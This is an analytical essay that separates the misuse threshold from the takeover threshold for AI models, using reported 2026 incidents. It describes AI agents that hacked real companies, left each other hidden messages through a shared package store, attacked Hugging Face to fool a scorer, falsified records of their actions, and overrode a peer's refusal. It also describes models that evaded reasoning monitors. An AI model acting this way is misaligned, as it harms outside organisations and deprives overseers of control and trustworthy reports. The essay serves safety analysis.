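Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks there is no safe range for the most important task. In his list of reasons to expect disaster, published by MIRI, he argues that the world can't count on everyone sticking to safe, weak problems, and that someone will eventually build a system that could destroy it. He concludes that the first careful developer would have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building such a system.

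*Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that Yudkowsky doesn't think there is any "weak pivotal act", meaning a pivotal act that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform. He argues, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that if a pivotal act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, and he knows of none they could do. On this view, U is past T.

The argument moves too quickly from what people haven't done to what they lack the intelligence to do. People leave a lot undone because they are slow, expensive and few. A good researcher might have been able to make any one of the 150 attempts to cure a model of deception, but few researchers could have made them all in two days. Large numbers of copies can also make AI of ordinary ability dangerous, though, so this reply works best when the copies do work that people can check, on computers that people can easily switch off.

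Carlsmith also doubts that safety has to come from a single decisive act. Thousands of smaller improvements to security, monitoring and international verification might achieve the same result, and each might need only a system well below T. Together they would still have to restrain or outpace the least careful developer, which Yudkowsky considers hopeless.

Rogero (2025) makes a similar argument about research in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. An AI system able to solve the alignment problem could also work out that its own aims differed from people's, and would wonder why it should help. A weaker system would get stuck or confidently give bad advice. He gives AI companies a 2% chance of finding a capability range that avoids both problems and staying within it.

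Buck Shlegeris replied that he had never counted on the systems being ignorant of their aims, and that people might get useful work out of them anyway. Ryan Greenblatt conceded that systems better than top experts at nearly all digital research could probably take over if people used them widely for several years without strong countermeasures. But he thinks weaker systems could help people make those systems trustworthy, and that this should be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman system. Rogero answered that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI specific goals.

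Much of this disagreement is about which task U refers to. If the task is to do all safety research in place of people, U is probably past T, because people would have to give the systems enough trust and access to make a takeover possible. If the task is to find better training methods that people can test, the experiments with Claude suggest that AI has already reached U. It is still unknown whether enough testable improvements would add up to a solution. Another commenter, Simon Lermen, compared alignment to an excavation that might be all sand or might have bedrock underneath. More diggers help with sand, but if there is bedrock that takes genius to break through, the useful-and-safe range is smaller and may not exist.

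Carlsmith gives a reason to think that it does. He expects any AI system capable of causing a loss of control to also be capable of first-rate alignment research, partly because a rogue system would eventually need to align its own successors. That would put U no later than T, at least in skill. But the argument doesn't cover a mediocre system that people put in charge of an army, which might reach T through its access alone. It also doesn't show that the gap is wide enough to use.

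### Separate limits for separate abilities

The discussion so far treats capability as a single scale. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes limiting some abilities and not others. The aim is a "Goldilocks Zone", in which a system is very good at what its job requires and too weak at other things to cause a catastrophe. An AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs would need to understand the literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. As a second layer of protection, people should be able to stop the system if it starts to do harm.

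Suppose an AI system gives serious help with chemical weapons once its chemistry score reaches 50, becomes useful for finding drugs at 70, and could take over once its score for hacking and persuasion reaches 60.

| System | Chemistry | Hacking and persuasion | Useful for finding drugs | Past M | Past T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker general model | 55 | 55 | No | Yes | No |
| Stronger general model | 75 | 75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
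| Specialist | 75 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |

If both scores always rose together, the order would be M-T-U and there would be no safe way to do the work. The specialist stays below the takeover limit but exceeds the misuse limit. Separate limits help when the dangerous ability differs from the useful one. When the same ability is both useful and dangerous, as chemistry is here, people have to control access instead.

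For safety research, the situation is nearly reversed. An agent that improves training methods doesn't need virology, so a developer could leave out the most dangerous biology and move M to the right with little loss. But the agent does need to understand how AI systems are trained and monitored, and a system would need the same knowledge to evade control. Mateusz therefore excludes alignment research as a whole, because people understand it too poorly to set reliable bounds, and allows AI to do only the parts that people can oversee or verify.

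Carlsmith accepts that alignment research involves unusually dangerous subjects, including psychology and computer security. He points out that models trained on ordinary internet text are exposed to these subjects anyway, and avoiding that would require a very different kind of training. He thinks the extra risk of using AI for the research is worth taking.

Present models have uneven abilities, and Mateusz gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a powerful tool that won't cause an existential catastrophe by itself. A gap in a general model's abilities is a less reliable safeguard, because the next version might close it. Users can also connect the chemistry specialist to a separate program that is good at hacking and persuasion. The pair may pass a limit that neither would pass alone, so the limits have to apply to the combined system.

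Software engineering is harder still. Mateusz would require an AI engineer to write good software but be unable to plant hidden weaknesses in it. An engineer who knows how to keep such weaknesses out of a program also knows a lot about how to put them in. A developer can restrict which programs the AI may change and have others check its work, but can't easily remove one skill and keep the other.

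## Mistakes that follow when the two limits are treated as one

An AI model specialized in chemistry can be past M, the limit for misuse, and still far from T, the limit for takeover. A verdict on one limit doesn't settle the other, but the wording of frameworks and company statements makes it easy to confuse the two, as two developments in 2026 show. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyberattack ability, and AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies with no human attacker directing them.

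### "It crossed a danger threshold, so it could overpower humanity"

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it had. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
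- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

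The definition covers only breaking in, not keeping control for months, running anything physical, or beating people who have noticed and are fighting back. Suppose a takeover requires both breaking into well-defended systems and then holding power against everyone who responds. If Astra has a 90% chance of breaking in, compared with 30% for an earlier model, and both have a 1% chance of then holding power, W, the chance of a successful takeover, rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. If both have a 50% chance of holding power, W rises from 15% to 45%. Crossing the threshold is therefore evidence of a higher takeover risk in both cases, but it doesn't show whether that risk is 0.9% or 45%.

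OpenAI's actions fit the narrower reading. It delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security, and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. If OpenAI had meant that Astra could defeat humanity, it presumably would not have started selling the model two days after its statement.

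Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) restated the definition of Critical correctly, although its headline called it a risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", but OpenAI had applied that rating to the model's ability and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The same confusion appeared before Astra, when Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release.

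Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026) covered the news alongside models that "went rogue" at Hugging Face and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let American authorities order AI systems shut down. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but a reader could easily have concluded that Critical means out of control. TechRadar's opinion piece *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* raised the possibility that AI was starting to control people, though it was responding to a post by OpenAI's chief executive and another outlet's report rather than to the label. None of these articles claimed that Astra could overpower humanity, but they left readers to infer it from the word "critical".

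### "It cannot take over, so it is safe to release"

Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance each year of taking over, and a takeover would kill all eight billion people. The expected toll is eight deaths a year. The model in the earlier example added 900 deaths a year by helping novices, so a regulator who checked only for takeover would approve a product whose misuse did over a hundred times as much harm. If the chance of takeover were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, and a regulator who checked only for misuse would miss the larger risk.

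Developers rarely state this inference outright, but some of their reassurances encourage readers to draw it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stressed that its Claude models had not copied themselves elsewhere, deliberately tried to escape, or pursued goals of their own, all of which is relevant to takeover. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to retrieve hidden information, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet.

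Three models did real damage without rare skills and without trying to gain power. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic described the techniques as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

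Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In July it had thought the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that the models were reckless.

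The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so the evidence about takeover had barely changed even though its view of the models' conduct had become much worse.

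Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its released products have safeguards that these tests lacked. Those are reasonable grounds for releasing a model. Being unable to take over is not enough, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can then run a copy.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, treat how capable a system may become and who may have it as separate decisions. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A developer that tests such a model with its safety training intact hasn't tested the version attackers will use. Toh and Jain would rate a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its use and safety record, then apply the strictest level of access control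 that any of the four requires, so a reassuring result on autonomy couldn't offset a worrying one on biology.

### "Trials show little help to novices, so the model is harmless"

Readers might draw this inference from the laboratory trial by Hong's team, because novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Even a much larger uplift trial would miss dangers like the attack on Hugging Face, because such trials measure help to novices and no novice received any in that attack.

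Trials also tend to test one person or one AI system at a time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents in that attack together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that an attack needs, and that one agent's discovery is enough for all. A test of 20 separate agents has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If 700 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 97%. The real figure would be lower if the agents had the same blind spots, but a tester who judged the group by those 20 failures would still badly underestimate it.

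A trial that finds little benefit from using a model supports only the claim that this particular model gave a particular kind of person little help with a particular task. That might justify looser filters on beginners' biology questions, but it doesn't justify letting agents work unsupervised on a company's network.

### "Safeguards against misusers also cover the AI's own conduct"

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic says much the same about its first three incidents. Both statements may well be true, but they could mislead readers into thinking that filters built to stop criminals will also stop a misbehaving model.

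OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but some used a shared store of software packages to leave one another messages, and found a way through it to the internet.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had already worked out how to produce the answers. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI reports that its scorer made no such check, so none of this improved the agents' scores.

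In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Staff had missed earlier signs. In late June, after an alert, they found agents using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

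The simplest reason the misuse safeguards didn't help is that they were off. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the cyber filters it applies to customers' use. Anthropic did the same in its tests. Suppose filters stop 99% of harmful actions, but 10% of a model's work happens with the filters off. If harmful actions are equally common in both settings, 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% of them get through. Improving the filters to 99.9% only reduces this to about 10.1%. Isolating the tests properly would help much more.

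Many precautions against misuse also depend on there being a misuser. A company can check customers' identities, ban suspicious accounts and reserve its best hacking tools for approved defenders, but none of this stops an agent whose only user is the company's own testing team. Filters that inspect what a model does can work in both cases. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that its filters for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. The inference is therefore partly right for filters like these, as long as they are switched on.

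Monitoring is harder when the evidence comes from the model being monitored. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. At OpenAI, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified record of an agent's actions. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer rather than people, but they could also mislead investigators, who have to read the same transcripts.

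Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also fail when the request comes from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards rests on the company's own tests after the event, and there is less outside evidence for it than for the company's account of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't check the claims in the company's report. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It responded with measures that included more isolated tests and more monitoring of the models' reasoning, which it probably wouldn't have needed if product filters had been enough.

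### "Words such as 'catastrophic' mean the same in every document"

The same event can count as a loss of control in one document and fall far short of a catastrophe in another. The table applies several published definitions to the Hugging Face attack.

| Term | Meaning in that document | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss of control", EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably, for several days, though OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed |
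| "Loss of control", xAI's 2025 framework | The threshold is a rate of dishonest answers on a test | The attack doesn't show either way |
| "Catastrophic risk", California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm comes close |
| "Severe harm", OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
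| "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework | A level of hacking ability | OpenAI gave this rating first to Astra, which wasn't involved |

"Critical" has two meanings even within OpenAI's definition. It names the level, and one of the two conditions for that level concerns attacks on "critical systems", where the word describes how much people depend on the system. Security engineers also call individual software flaws critical. A headline about a critical AI cyber risk could be using any of these three meanings.

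OpenAI also describes cyber danger differently in two documents. The Critical threshold specifies what a model can do without human intervention. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to show legal compliance, refers to "enabling" large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier for malicious people or increasing their impact. That second description is an awkward fit for an attack with no human attacker, which the first easily covers.

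Such differences can make a true statement misleading. Suppose an AI-directed cyberattack with no human oversight could kill 200 people. A California official would call that a catastrophic risk, while a company using OpenAI's scale could truthfully say it had found no risk of severe harm. To compare the two statements, a reader needs to know how many people might die, who or what would cause the deaths, and whether people could recover afterwards.

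### When one list can warn of both dangers

The best argument for a single list of dangerous abilities is that human attackers and rogue AI systems need many of the same ones. A system would probably have to hack to spread beyond its developer's control, and it would need knowledge of biology to threaten people with a pathogen. If M comes well before T, a developer that watches for M will get an early warning of T without having to define takeover.

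An example with invented numbers shows how informative the warning would be. Suppose 1% of the models a developer might build could take over. In the first column of results, 95% of those models would already have crossed the cyber threshold, as would 20% of the models that couldn't take over. The second column assumes that only half of the models able to take over would have crossed it, because the rest would rely on manipulation or on power that people had given them.

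| Result of the cyber test | Chance the model could take over, strong link | Chance the model could take over, weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600 | 0.6%, or about 1 in 160 |
| Past the threshold | 4.6% | 2.5% |

With the strong link, a model that stays below the threshold is very unlikely to be able to take over. A model that crosses it probably can't take over either, but the chance is high enough to investigate. With the weak link, a result below the threshold is ten times less reassuring. The cyber threshold is therefore better at clearing a model than at convicting it, and only if several conditions hold:

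- **Takeover needs the tested skill.** A cyber test gives little warning about a mediocre hacker that is brilliant at manipulating officials, or about a system that already commands an army.
- **The test covers what the AI can do alone.** Testers have to remove the filters and give the model the tools, time and number of copies it might have in use. A trial with novices would not be enough.
- **The warning comes early.** There has to be time to prepare between the threshold and T, and faster AI research could shorten it.
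- **Crossing the threshold leads to precautions against both dangers.** Better filters for customers won't protect the company from its own agents.
- **A later warning exists.** Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber level. Once every new model is past it, the threshold can no longer show how close any of them is to T.

Astra is a good example of the fourth condition. OpenAI said that its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A single threshold, drawn up for cyberattacks, led it to strengthen its protections against both.

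But the warning came late, because agents had attacked Hugging Face seven weeks before OpenAI rated any model Critical. OpenAI had treated models as High, the level below, since February, but hadn't isolated its tests well enough in response. Astra also fails the last condition, because the list has no higher cyber threshold for its successors to cross. A single list can give a first warning, but a developer whose models have triggered it needs a separate test for takeover.

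### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in misuse tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. So the model also needs external filters and people who investigate suspicious accounts.

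To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI recreated parts of the Hugging Face tests and watched for attempts to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that across more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

The same overview reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When told to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. This makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret. If monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while behaving just as badly. The recreated tests are better evidence because they measure what the model did, though Anthropic's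 experience suggests that a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so in the real world.

| | Misuse test | Takeover test |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How much more harm could attackers do with Astra than without it? | Could copies of Astra gain lasting power over humanity if they tried? |
| **Main evidence** | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems | It has the same hacking skill and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI's overview reports no test of holding power against resistance |
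| **Verdict** | Probably past M without safeguards; OpenAI judges it acceptable with them | Not shown to be past T, and OpenAI's overview gives no estimate of W |
| **What could change the verdict** | Wider access, weaker filters, theft, or better computer security | More connections, more copies, or slower detection |
| **Precautions OpenAI reports** | Refusals, filters, stricter treatment of risky accounts, limited access to advanced cyber abilities | Isolated development, alignment tests before internal use, monitoring that can stop the model |
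| **Further precautions the test calls for** | Independent attempts to defeat the filters, and help for defenders to repair flaws first | Limits on what the model may control, rehearsed shutdowns of every copy, and tests of whether a hidden copy could survive |

Encrypting the model's files helps guard against both misuse and takeover, because a thief could steal the files and a rogue model could try to copy them. Other precautions depend on the request. If an anonymous customer asks Astra to write an attack and gives it no tools, Astra should refuse under the misuse test, and the takeover test adds little. If a well-known electricity company wants to connect Astra to its control network to look for flaws, there are few objections under the misuse test because the customer is a legitimate defender. The takeover test is stricter here because the connection would give the model power over something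 people depend on. OpenAI and the electricity company should first make sure they can watch what Astra does there and cut it off without losing control of the grid.
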